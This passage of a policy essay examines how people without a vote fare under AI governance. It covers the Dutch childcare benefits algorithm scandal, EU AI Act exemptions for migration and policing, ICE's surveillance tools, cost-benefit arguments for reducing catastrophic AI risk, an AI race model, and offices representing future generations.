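
That year the tax office, which pays the benefit, began using a self-learning program to choose which applications to check. The program gave each application a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International explains that foreign nationality raised the score, and that the program gave officials no reason for flagging an application.

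The tax office said it needed to know whether applicants lived in the country lawfully, which was a condition of the benefit. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the office didn't need to know their nationality for this, and that using it was discriminatory. It also found that after a tip about one group of Ghanaian nationals, officials had searched for every applicant with Ghanaian nationality. The tax office had also kept records of the second nationalities of 1.4 million Dutch citizens for years after it should have deleted them.

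A high score led only to a check, but the penalties that could follow were sometimes ruinous. The tax office read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove they had paid a few hundred euros of their own share might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and parents lost homes, jobs and marriages. Officials also refused an affordable payment plan to parents they decided had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

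Some victims did not have a high risk score. A fraud team also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their clients, assuming that about 80% of those clients were cheating. In 2014 it stopped payments to around 300 families who used an agency in Eindhoven, many of them with Turkish or Moroccan backgrounds.

Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took the case to court and to the national ombudsman. The ombudsman found in 2017 that the tax office had treated the parents unfairly, but few people noticed. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking ministers for documents, and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL showed how widespread the problem was. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading, which it had upheld for years. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020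 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and blamed parliament and the judges as well as ministers. The government resigned in January 2021.

The Dutch government promised each victim of the childcare benefits scandal at least €30,000. It has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims, though many waited years for full compensation. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. In 2022 the government opened a public register of the algorithms it uses.

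### What the vote failed to do

Many of the victims were Dutch citizens, so they could vote throughout. But a seat in parliament takes about 70,000 votes, so the 40,000 recognized parents couldn't have filled one even if they had all backed the same party. The victims lived all over the country, and for years most of them didn't know that there were others or that a program might have singled them out. In the election two months after the government resigned, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again and gained a seat.

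The vote may even have made things worse, because many voters were angry about benefit fraud, especially by foreigners, and politicians responded. This fits the premise that elected governments weigh a harm mainly by how much it affects voters, since fraud cost every taxpayer a little, while the crackdown ruined a small minority. A lawyer, an ombudsman, reporters and two stubborn legislators eventually forced a change.

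### Migration and policing in the EU AI Act

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act would stop a repeat of the Dutch program. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a similar example of banned "social scoring", in which a welfare agency uses AI to estimate the probability of benefit fraud from unrelated data such as ethnic origin. The Dutch program came close to this, although a government could argue that nationality has some connection to eligibility.

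The Act is more permissive at the border. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* classifies a system that ranks visa applicants by their likelihood of overstaying, using nationality and similar proxies, as "high-risk". This means it is legal but subject to safeguards, unless it amounts to scoring people's social behavior over time and across contexts. So a government might break the law by using nationality to assess a mother's benefits claim in Rotterdam, but not by using it to assess her sister's visa application. The difference has some justification, because visa rules already treat nationalities differently.

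The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, but several of the bans are weaker for migrants or people under police investigation. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, points out that one ban exempts law enforcement altogether.

| Practice | What the Act bans | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions | Use at work and in schools | AI lie detectors in border and visa interviews |
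| Inferring race, beliefs or sexuality from biometric data | Most uses | Use by law enforcement |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | Predictions based solely on profiling or personality | Most predictions of who will migrate irregularly |
| Live facial recognition | Police use in public places, with exceptions | Identity checks at border crossings |

High-risk systems also include software used to assess whether an asylum seeker's story is plausible, or to guess where they come from by how they speak. Developers must manage the risks, use suitable data and let humans oversee the system. Normally two people must also confirm a facial recognition match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing and migration if they consider it disproportionate.

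These safeguards were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, because the technical standards weren't ready. The delay also covers AI for hiring and credit scoring, so it isn't evidence that legislators cared less about migrants. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to make existing high-risk systems comply.

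AI in the EU's large policing and migration databases has even longer to comply. If it is in service before August 2, 2027, it has until December 31, 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text. The databases include the Schengen Information System, which border guards use to check for alerts, and others that hold the fingerprints of asylum seekers and visa applicants. The Act's bans already apply to these databases, so the extension is not quite the "total exemption from the law until 2030" that Jones and Lanneau (2025) describe in *Automating Authority*. But most of the databases mainly hold information about foreigners, so this extension is better evidence of neglect than the general delay is.

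Outsiders will struggle to check any of this. Most high-risk systems go into a public register, but the European Commission's *Article 49* shows that systems for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even there, developers don't have to describe the data a system uses or how it works, and agencies don't have to summarize its likely effect on people's rights. If a border agency built a program like the Dutch one, the program's entry wouldn't need to mention nationality. Regulators can still demand the full documents, but they would first need a reason to ask for them.

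### AI in American immigration enforcement

The US government publishes more about its systems. The Department of Homeland Security listed 238 uses of AI in January 2026, 86 of them for law enforcement. Customs and Border Protection had 49 of those 86 and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had 29, according to MeriTalk. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE had added 25 uses since the previous summer.

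One of the additions was Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents scan a person's face or fingerprints in the street. It draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion images of faces, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Agents started using it in May 2025, but eight months later ICE still hadn't finished assessing its impact or set up a way for people to appeal a wrong result. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a case in which the app misidentified a woman twice during a raid. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status.

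Another tool, Palantir's ELITE, shows agents a map of people they might deport, with a score for how likely each address is to be right. White House rules require extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The department decided that ELITE wasn't high-impact because it only supplies addresses. But Hendrix observes that those addresses help ICE decide which neighborhoods to raid. The department also decided that 48 other uses of AI weren't high-impact, although the rules presumed they were.

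Agencies had to put the safeguards in place by April 3, 2026, or stop using the systems. Homeland Security didn't publish its updated inventory until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). By then it had filled in most of the missing safeguards. It had also retired the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while awaiting a decision. But ICE had relabeled a license plate reader as a pilot, which can exempt a tool from the rules, and deleted the section on its safeguards. ICE had also used AI translation in immigration interviews for a year before disclosing it in the update.

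These tools affect voters too. Agents have used Mobile Fortify on American protesters, and a letter from the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026) cites cases in which agents told US citizens that they were being recorded with facial recognition. In *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*, Kimery (2026) reports that ICE has also analyzed voter data on a large scale and plans to load it into ELITE.

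Public opinion turned against ICE in early 2026. Hendrix cites polling in which more Americans supported abolishing the agency than opposed it. But the shift came after federal agents killed American citizens in Minneapolis, so the polling is weak evidence of whether voters object to ICE's software, or would have objected if only noncitizens had been harmed.

### Children and companion chatbots

Legislators have moved faster for children. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the chatbot and campaigned for new laws. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had also killed himself, sued OpenAI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, that October.

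Only four legislators voted against the final bill, and the law took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. They must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

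The EU has shown a similar urgency. The regulation that postponed the safeguards for migrants by 16 months also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or fake nude images of real people without their consent. It set December 2, 2026, as the start date for those bans, less than five months after legislators signed the regulation. (The second ban protects adults too, and a ban doesn't need the technical standards that delayed the other rules.)

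Parents don't always win, though. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors. Technology companies had lobbied against it, and Newsom said it might stop minors from using such tools at all.

### Missing votes or missing allies

Children can't vote either, so lacking a vote doesn't by itself lead to weak protection. But children have parents who vote, and other voters easily imagine themselves in those parents' place. Garcia had no vote in California, but she could speak to millions of California voters who feared the same thing happening to their own children. Voters are less likely to imagine themselves in an asylum seeker's place, because few expect to ever face an asylum interview.

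However, legislators may simply be reluctant to restrict their own agencies. Chatbot laws restrict companies, while the missing safeguards for migrants would restrict the government. The EU AI Act is some evidence against this explanation, because it does restrict governments where most of the people affected can vote. It limits police use of live facial recognition in public places, and its ban on using AI to read emotions covers state schools. The limits are looser at the border, where many more of the people affected are foreigners.

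Comparing migrant children with citizens' children is a useful test, because most migrant children's parents can't vote. Since June 2026, EU countries have had to take fingerprints and facial images from asylum seekers as young as six and store them in a central database. The minimum age used to be 14. Children with EU passports don't have to give fingerprints until they are 12, and those are stored on the passport's chip. The EU says the change will help find missing and trafficked children, which may be true, but it would probably have met more resistance if it had applied to voters' children.

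Security partly explains the weak safeguards. The exemption that lets police infer race or beliefs from biometric data covers citizens as well as migrants, so the lack of a vote can't explain it. Jones and Lanneau found an internal document crediting a little-known group of senior police officers with "important changes" to EU governments' position on the Act, including exceptions to the publication of police AI systems. Some secrecy is reasonable, because fraudsters could exploit the details of a fraud-detection system. But ICE's tools are named in a public inventory, so security doesn't seem to require the EU to hide even the existence of similar systems.

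Legal status can justify some differences in treatment. A government may refuse entry to foreigners but not to its own citizens, so it has reason to ask visa applicants about their nationality. That doesn't justify denying people an appeal against a face-scanning app's result, because the app might get their legal status wrong.

The effects of prejudice are harder to separate from those of lacking a vote, since the same people often face both. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that the burden of these tools falls unevenly by race. In 2019 tests, the US standards agency found that many facial recognition programs produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. A Black citizen can therefore face a higher risk of a false match despite having a vote.

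Prejudice can evidently weaken the protection that a vote gives. The Dutch tax office went on storing immigrants' second nationalities after they had become full citizens. If the missing vote were the whole problem, suspicion of them should have ended then. In 2022 the Dutch government admitted that there had been institutional racism in the office's fraud work.

For prisoners, having some allies who vote may not be enough either. *MIT Technology Review* reported in December 2025 that Securus, which runs phone services for American prisons, had trained an AI model on years of inmates' calls and was testing it to detect planned crimes. Many of the relatives on those calls can vote, but there are far fewer of them than there are parents, and most other voters have little sympathy for prisoners.

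## Whether shared danger or concern for others makes up for missing votes

Foreigners and future people might not need a vote if voters face the same danger, or if enough voters care what happens to them. Shared danger could protect everyone from the worst AI disasters, but not a protester whom police abroad identify using American software. In American politics, only other people's concern could protect that protester.

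### What a self-interested America would spend

Shulman and Thornley estimate what preventing a global catastrophe would be worth to Americans alone. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

Their risk figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the danger over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these make about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. They assume a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so the average American's risk of dying in one is about 1% a decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

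They then work out what it would be worth to reduce that risk:

1. The US government spends $400 billion on a ten-year program of vaccine development, pathogen monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research.
2. The program lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.
3. Each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. Among 330 million people, this saves an average of 181,500 lives.
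4. The Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million in its lowest estimate, which reflects what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. At that price the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of this benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. The program therefore pays for itself even if benefits to foreigners and future people are ignored. The 330 million include children and noncitizens, but the seven in ten residents who can vote would still gain about $450 billion.

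### The assumptions that matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Benefit to Americans |
|---|---|
| None | $646 billion |
| A life is worth $11.8 million, the department's main estimate | $1.09 trillion |
| The discount rate is 3% | $945 billion |
| The risk falls by 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion |
| The risk falls by 0.05 points | $323 billion |
| The risk falls by 0.01 points | $65 billion |

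Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose a low value for a life and a high discount rate, so more typical figures would strengthen their case. The result depends mainly on how much the program would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think one in 200 is more likely. If the true figure were below about one in 1,600, the program's costs to Americans would exceed its benefits to them.

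The 1% risk of death only helps make a cut of 0.1 percentage points look plausible, since the program would need to remove about a twentieth of the danger. It doesn't enter the calculation.

AI safety and governance also account for only $10 billion of the $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley list before rounding up, while pandemic measures account for about $300 billion. The pandemic measures would be worth funding even if no catastrophe could kill 5 billion people. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes once a century, lowering the yearly risk by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than these measures would cost per year.

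The $10 billion for AI needs a separate justification, but one is easy to give. On the same cautious assumptions, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000. Ord's estimate for AI also assumed only a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120. That timeline looks too slow after the progress of the past few years, so more of the danger may fall in this decade than if it were spread evenly over time.

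However, the main drawback of AI safety may be delays to useful models, and perhaps a lost lead over rivals, rather than spending on research grants. The $10 billion doesn't account for those delays or that lost lead. The calculation therefore strongly supports precautions with small drawbacks but is much less informative about those with large ones.

### Why governments don't protect their own voters

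If the program is worth its cost to Americans alone, indifference to foreigners can't explain why the government spends so little. In 2019 it spent about $3 billion on biosecurity. Ord estimated that in 2020 the whole world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI. Spending has surely grown since then, but the program would cost an average of $40 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley offer several explanations. People find it hard to grasp how likely or how bad a global catastrophe would be. Someone who campaigns for prevention bears much of the burden but gets a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians have little incentive to take up the issue because few voters know about the risks. Preventing a pandemic may also win as few votes as flood protection does.

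Governments seem to neglect voters too, which weakens the claim that missing votes are the problem. It also weakens the reply that shared danger protects everyone, because a patient in Accra gains nothing from sharing a danger with Americans if the American government doesn't protect Americans from it.

### Where national self-interest stops

Suppose a different measure would reduce the risk by the same 0.1 points but cost $1 trillion. Americans would gain only $646 billion, so the United States would lose by paying for it alone. Shulman and Thornley use this example to show the value of cooperation, since a coalition of countries that shared the cost would gain more than it spent.

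In the same example, a little concern for foreigners would be enough. If a foreigner's life is also worth $7 million, people abroad would gain about $17 trillion, and the United States should pay the whole bill if it gives those gains a weight of just 2%. If we value foreign lives at a fifth of that, because people in poorer countries have less money to spend on safety, the weight needed is about 10%.

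A trillion dollars is not a firm limit, because at the department's main estimate of $11.8 million a life, the benefit to Americans alone would cover the cost. But above some price, a measure is no longer worthwhile for Americans even though it is still an excellent bargain for the world.

Ord pointed out in a reply to the paper that smaller countries reach that price much sooner. Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States, and he thought its government valued a life at about £2 million. He concluded that the $400 billion program would fail a British cost-benefit test by a factor of about 25. That seems too pessimistic. At £2 million a life, Britain would gain roughly $50 billion, so the program would still fail, but by a factor of about eight.

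Ord also objected that a program can look worthwhile on average and still include a lot of waste. If the best half of the program produced nearly all of the benefit, a government following cost-benefit analysis would fund that half and drop the rest. He is right, although the AI portion is so cheap that it would probably survive. He doubted that coalitions would make up the shortfall, since countries often fail to reach agreements that would benefit all of them. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an encouraging exception, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that it succeeded partly because the United States stood to gain even by acting alone.

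The US government has authority over many of the leading frontier AI developers, and it can protect 330 million of its own people by regulating a handful of companies. That gives it a reason to regulate, but it also has the most to gain from letting those companies move fast.

### Racing to build AI first

The country that wins a race to build powerful AI would keep most of the profit and military advantage, but a disaster could strike everyone. Suppose skipping some safety tests would make the United States more likely to stay ahead, which would be worth $200 billion to the country, but would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, before discounting, the extra danger would cost Americans about $127 billion and everyone else about $3.3 trillion. A government that counted only Americans would skip the tests, but it would run them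 if it gave foreigners 3% as much weight as Americans.

Even $200 billion overstates the benefit to the world, because part of what the United States gains by finishing first is another country's loss.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team responds to the others. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

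If nobody knows how able any team is, n teams will settle on

s = µ / (en)

or on full safety if this comes to more than 1. At that level, a team that cut its safety slightly would gain just enough from a better chance of winning to offset the extra danger.

For two countries, A and B, with µ and e both equal to 1, the formula gives a safety level of 50%, so half of all races end in disaster. The table compares this outcome with those of other choices the countries could make.

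| A's safety | B's safety | Chance of disaster | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% | 44% | 12.5% | 44% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 82% | 100% | 12% | 54% | 33% |

If A alone chooses full safety, it halves its own chance of success and barely reduces the danger, because B usually wins. Both countries do much better if they agree on full safety. But each can then gain a little by secretly cutting corners, so an agreement would need a way to catch cheating.

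People in other countries have no part in this bargain. Ghanaians who would benefit equally from either country's AI would want both to choose full safety, but neither A nor B has to consult them. Everyone in this model shares the danger fully, yet that does not restrain the two countries creating it.

If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the two countries choose full safety and the danger disappears, as long as neither knows how able it or its rival is. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that this knowledge increases the danger. With e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each country knows only its own ability, and 42% if each knows both abilities. A country that knows it is behind, or that its rival is close, has more reason to take risks.

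These percentages depend on how much a team can gain by cutting corners, which the model assumes, so they aren't forecasts. If µ were 2 instead of 1, so that ability mattered more, the two countries in the first example would choose full safety despite their enmity. The model also assumes that safety work only slows a team down, whereas some safety research makes AI systems more useful.

### Whether voters will pay for global policies

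Voters who cared enough about foreigners could make a government take precautions that self-interest doesn't justify. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) tested such concern using climate policy in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*. In 2023 they surveyed 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain about a plan to cap the world's carbon emissions, auction the right to emit, and divide the money equally among all the world's adults. Respondents learned that typical people in their own country would lose money, but 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans still supported the plan.

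Some respondents may have said they supported the climate plan to look generous. To check, Fabre and colleagues showed people a list of policies and asked how many they supported, but not which ones. They compared answers to lists with and without the plan, which let them estimate its support without learning any one person's view. The estimates were two or three points lower than when people were asked directly, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also asked whether people would sign a petition for the plan, and promised to send the results to the head of state's office. On this question, European support fell to 69%, while American support hardly changed.

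Candidates didn't seem to lose votes by backing the plan either. Adding it to an imaginary progressive platform made no clear difference in four of the countries and raised support by 11 points in France. In another experiment, which left out American Republicans, the plan made a platform 9 to 13 points more popular in Britain, Germany and France, with no clear effect in the United States or Spain. Better public services, such as health care and housing, usually had the largest effects, 15 to 18 points in most countries.

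This is good evidence that voters will tolerate a policy that costs them money and helps poorer countries, but weaker evidence that they support it for foreigners' sake, because voters also benefit from a stable climate. When Fabre and colleagues asked people to discuss the plan in their own words, about a quarter mentioned the environment and only a tenth mentioned poverty.

Support might not last through an election campaign. It was 11 points lower among Americans who first read six arguments against the plan and three in favor. Support was also partisan, at 74% among Biden voters and 26% among Trump voters.

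### Stated support for aid and actual spending

Foreign aid is a clearer test of concern for foreigners, because most of the direct benefit goes to them. After Fabre and colleagues told respondents how much their country spent on aid, 62% wanted to spend more and fewer than 16% wanted to spend less. But only 17% wanted an increase without conditions. Among those who set conditions, 73% wanted to be sure the money would reach people in need, and 48% wanted other rich countries to give more too.

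Governments have recently cut foreign aid, even though most people say they want more of it. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, and Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defense. The conditions people attach to their support for aid help explain how governments can do this. A voter who doubts that the money reaches the poor can accept a cut without feeling selfish.

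Voters also don't seem to see elections mainly as a way to help foreigners. When asked whom they defend when they vote, 42% chose all humans or all sentient beings, 33% chose their fellow citizens, and 15% chose themselves and their families. The 42% is impressive, but the question was abstract, and the answers don't show whether those people would switch parties over an aid cut. Voters' opposition to arms sales to abusive governments has had little effect for much the same reason.

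### How much a stranger abroad counts

In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) come closer to measuring the weight people give to foreigners. They asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide an imaginary $1,000 between a random stranger from their own country and one from anywhere in the world. Respondents couldn't keep any of it and had to assume that both strangers had the same standard of living.

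On average, the stranger from anywhere in the world got 37.5%. To turn this into a weight, suppose that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who has received twice as much. A person who gives foreigners a weight of w will then give the foreigner this share of the money:

w / (1 + w)

A share of 37.5% implies a weight of 60%, which is far above the 2% that would justify the trillion-dollar measure.

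But respondents wanted their governments to be less generous. Cappelen and colleagues also asked whether people agreed that the national government should focus on helping the poor at home rather than elsewhere. The average answer was between "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree", even among people who had split the money about equally.

The two answers are consistent if people think each government is responsible for its own poor. That belief is less relevant to a dangerous AI release, where a government may be exposing foreigners to harm instead of declining to help them. Strong opposition to abusive arms sales suggests that voters distinguish between the two. None of these questions mentioned AI, though, so it is uncertain how far voters would go to protect foreigners from it.

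Living under democracy may make people less partial to their own group. Cappelen and colleagues found that people with more experience of democracy divided money more evenly between people close to them and strangers, even compared with others in the same country. That result depends on how they corrected answers that respondents or interviewers seemed to have reversed, and without the corrections it could be due to chance. If it holds up, it favors democracy, because voters would care somewhat more about outsiders than people who have lived under autocrats do.

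### Turning concern into policy

The 60% figure compares two strangers, so it leaves out voters' concern for themselves. Suppose a voter would be a tenth as upset if each of her compatriots lost $100 as she would be if she lost $100 herself, and that she counts each foreigner at 60% of a compatriot. If all voters are like her, and the government simply adds up what they want, harm to a citizen counts as 1.1, with 1 coming from the victim's own concern and 0.1 from everyone else's. The same harm to a foreigner counts as 0.06, so the government gives a foreigner about 5.5% of the weight it gives a citizen.

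| Voters' concern for all their compatriots, relative to themselves | Government's weight on foreigners |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 10% | 5.5% |
| 4% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

By this rough estimate, even quite selfish voters could want their government to fund the trillion-dollar measure, but wanting it to give people without a vote anything close to equal weight would take remarkable concern for others. The table is also based on the assumption that officials respond to this concern as readily as to voters' self-interest, and the record on aid and arms suggests that they often don't.

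One remedy is to count voters' concern for others in the government's cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley endorse a proposal by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein to include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The US Justice Department has already done something similar. In 2010 it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. In 2012 it estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape, and used the figure to support a rule protecting prisoners, many of whom can't vote.

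The value of Americans' own safety falls $354 billion short of the cost of the trillion-dollar measure, and concern for foreigners would have to make up the difference. That is about $1,070 for each American, or a little over $100 a year for ten years. Shulman and Thornley use a much smaller figure, $5 a year, to illustrate what people might pay for refuges to help civilization recover from a catastrophe. An agency could ask people whether they would pay $100 a year. Each American's share would fall if other countries contributed.

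But under this method, foreigners' safety would be worth only what Americans would pay for it. If Americans lost interest in Ghana, the official value of protecting a hospital in Accra would fall to zero, no matter how much its patients would pay to be safe.

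## Representatives and courts for people without a vote

Voters' concern for outsiders can fade, so some countries have tried to protect them through institutions. A country can appoint an official to speak for people without a vote, let some of them vote, let a minority of legislators delay harmful laws, or let judges intervene. None of these reforms requires a treaty, but the voters and politicians they restrain can usually undo them.

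### Offices for future generations

*Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations* (Smith, 2019) compares independent offices in Israel, Hungary and Wales. Finland gave a similar job to a committee of legislators.

| Office | Years | Strongest power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | 2001–2006 | Taking time to prepare an opinion, which could delay a bill | Parliament left the post empty |
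| Hungary's commissioner | 2008–2011 | Suspending official decisions | A much weaker deputy ombudsman took over |
| Wales's commissioner | Since 2016 | Reviewing public bodies and recommending changes | Still operating |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993 | Advising other committees | Still operating |

The Israeli commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, received every bill that came before the Knesset, Israel's parliament. If he decided that a bill mattered to future people, the committee handling it had to invite him and give him reasonable time to collect data, according to the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016). This let him delay legislation. Shoham wrote that doing so risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", so he used the power rarely and only behind the scenes.

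Members of the Knesset still complained that the commission cost too much and had too much authority to interfere in their work. FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes one member who thought the commission had gone beyond supplying facts to judging what was good or bad, "depriving us of our role". Some religious members also suspected Shoham of a secular bias.

Hungary's commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, investigated citizens' complaints, mainly about the environment. He never used his power to suspend official decisions, partly because his staff was small and partly because he thought an overseer shouldn't govern. The ruling party, Fidesz, removed many checks on its power when it wrote a new constitution in 2011, and Fülöp had also clashed with some of the government's wealthy supporters. The deputy ombudsman who replaced him can't open an investigation without a superior's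 agreement.

People often asked Shoham who had authorized him to speak for the unborn. The simplest answer is the Knesset, whose speaker appointed him from candidates recommended by a panel of three legislators and three academics. Smith calls this kind of authority "derivative legitimacy", a term from the historian Pierre Rosanvallon. An elected legislature that knows it tends to neglect the future can create a body to correct for this. That is a good reply to the charge that these offices are undemocratic, but the legislature can also close an office that irritates its members.

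In *Four Branches Model of Government*, Tremmel (2021) would let such offices propose laws but not delay or block them, so that elected legislators make the final decision. The Welsh commissioner's office, which also cannot block laws, has outlasted the Israeli and Hungarian offices. But three cases are too few to show that weaker offices survive longer, especially since Fidesz was weakening Hungary's independent institutions in general.

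An adviser can still have some influence. Sophie Howe, the commissioner at the time, opposed a motorway that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government canceled it in 2019. The first minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much Howe's opposition mattered. Her successor, Derek Walker, wants the law behind the office to "work harder and faster", but FDSD's *Political institutions and policymaking* reports that the office's finances are under severe pressure.

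Smith suggests that these offices use panels of randomly chosen citizens to study issues and advise on them. The panels could bring in a wider range of views about what future people need, and give more voters a reason to defend the office. This seems sensible, though a government as determined as Hungary's could ignore the panels too.

None of the four has had much influence over frontier AI. The Israeli commission, whose remit included technology, closed in 2006. Finland's committee has done the most. It assesses new technologies for parliament, published a survey of 100 of them in 2018, and questioned a chatbot as a witness in 2021. But it rarely handles bills itself, and it is unclear whether its work has changed any AI law.

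These offices do little for foreigners. The Israeli commissioner couldn't take up defense or foreign affairs, so the office couldn't have covered AI weapons or, probably, some exports of surveillance software. Welsh law is broader, because one of its goals is "a globally responsible Wales", but the Welsh government doesn't license exports or regulate AI developers. Residents without a vote can benefit more from an ordinary ombudsman, though the Dutch ombudsman's criticism of the tax office had little effect at first.

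### Speaking for the residents of 2060

Anyone who represents future people has to guess what they would want. In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have tried to improve these guesses by asking people to imagine living in the future, a method they call Future Design.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, groups of three people chose between two sums of real money. The larger sum reduced what later groups could earn, while the smaller one didn't. Only 28% of ordinary groups took the smaller sum, compared with 60% of groups in which the researchers asked one member to speak for the later groups. Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but taking the smaller sum cost them money.

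In 2015 and 2016, the town of Yahaba in northern Japan had some residents plan real policy as if they were living there in 2060. Two groups planned the town's future this way, and two others planned it as themselves. Each present-day group then negotiated with a 2060 group until they agreed on a list of measures. More than half of the agreed measures came from the 2060 groups. In *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues cite this study and a later one as evidence that people who deliberate as an imagined future generation are more likely to support long-term policies.

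With only four groups, a few persuasive residents could have produced the Yahaba result. The method also suits town planning better than AI, because people in 2060 will need clean water, but nobody knows what AI systems they will live with. A resident speaking for people in 2060 could more confidently oppose choices that are hard to reverse, since these limit what future people can decide.

Foreigners can state their own views, so no one has to imagine them. If the US government wanted to know how a model's release might affect hospitals abroad, it could invite a hospital manager from Accra to meet one from Ohio.

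### Changing who can vote

Governments could give some residents without a vote the right to vote. Since 1975, New Zealand has let noncitizens vote in national elections if they have the right to stay indefinitely and have lived there for a year. Sweden began letting noncitizens vote in local elections in 1976, and the political scientist Kåre Vernby found that spending on schools and social services then rose in places where they made up more of the electorate.

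The all-subjected principle supports giving noncitizens a vote, because they must obey the same laws as their neighbors. Opponents usually object that immigrants who want a vote can become citizens. That objection is fair if they can do so within a few years, but many noncitizens in the United States have no way to qualify.

Local votes give noncitizens little influence over AI at the border, because national governments run immigration systems. Even New Zealand's rule on noncitizen voting leaves out people on temporary visas and most asylum seekers awaiting a decision, who are among the people most exposed to these systems. Courts can also undo such reforms. In 2025, New York State's highest court struck down a law the New York City Council passed in 2021 to let about 800,000 noncitizens vote in city elections.

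Lowering the voting age would let some children vote. Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007, and researchers found that 16- and 17-year-olds chose parties that matched their views about as well as older voters did. Averchenkova and colleagues present arguments for following Austria's example and for "youth quotas" to bring more young people into politics. In the United States, a voting age of 16 would add roughly 8.5 million voters but still exclude almost nine in ten children, including anyone aged 14, as Sewell Setzer was.

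Parents could vote on behalf of younger children. The demographer Paul Demeny suggested this in 1986, and some members of the German parliament have proposed it since, without success. In 2011, Hungary's government considered giving mothers an extra vote but dropped the idea. In the United States, children's ballots would make up nearly a quarter of all possible votes.

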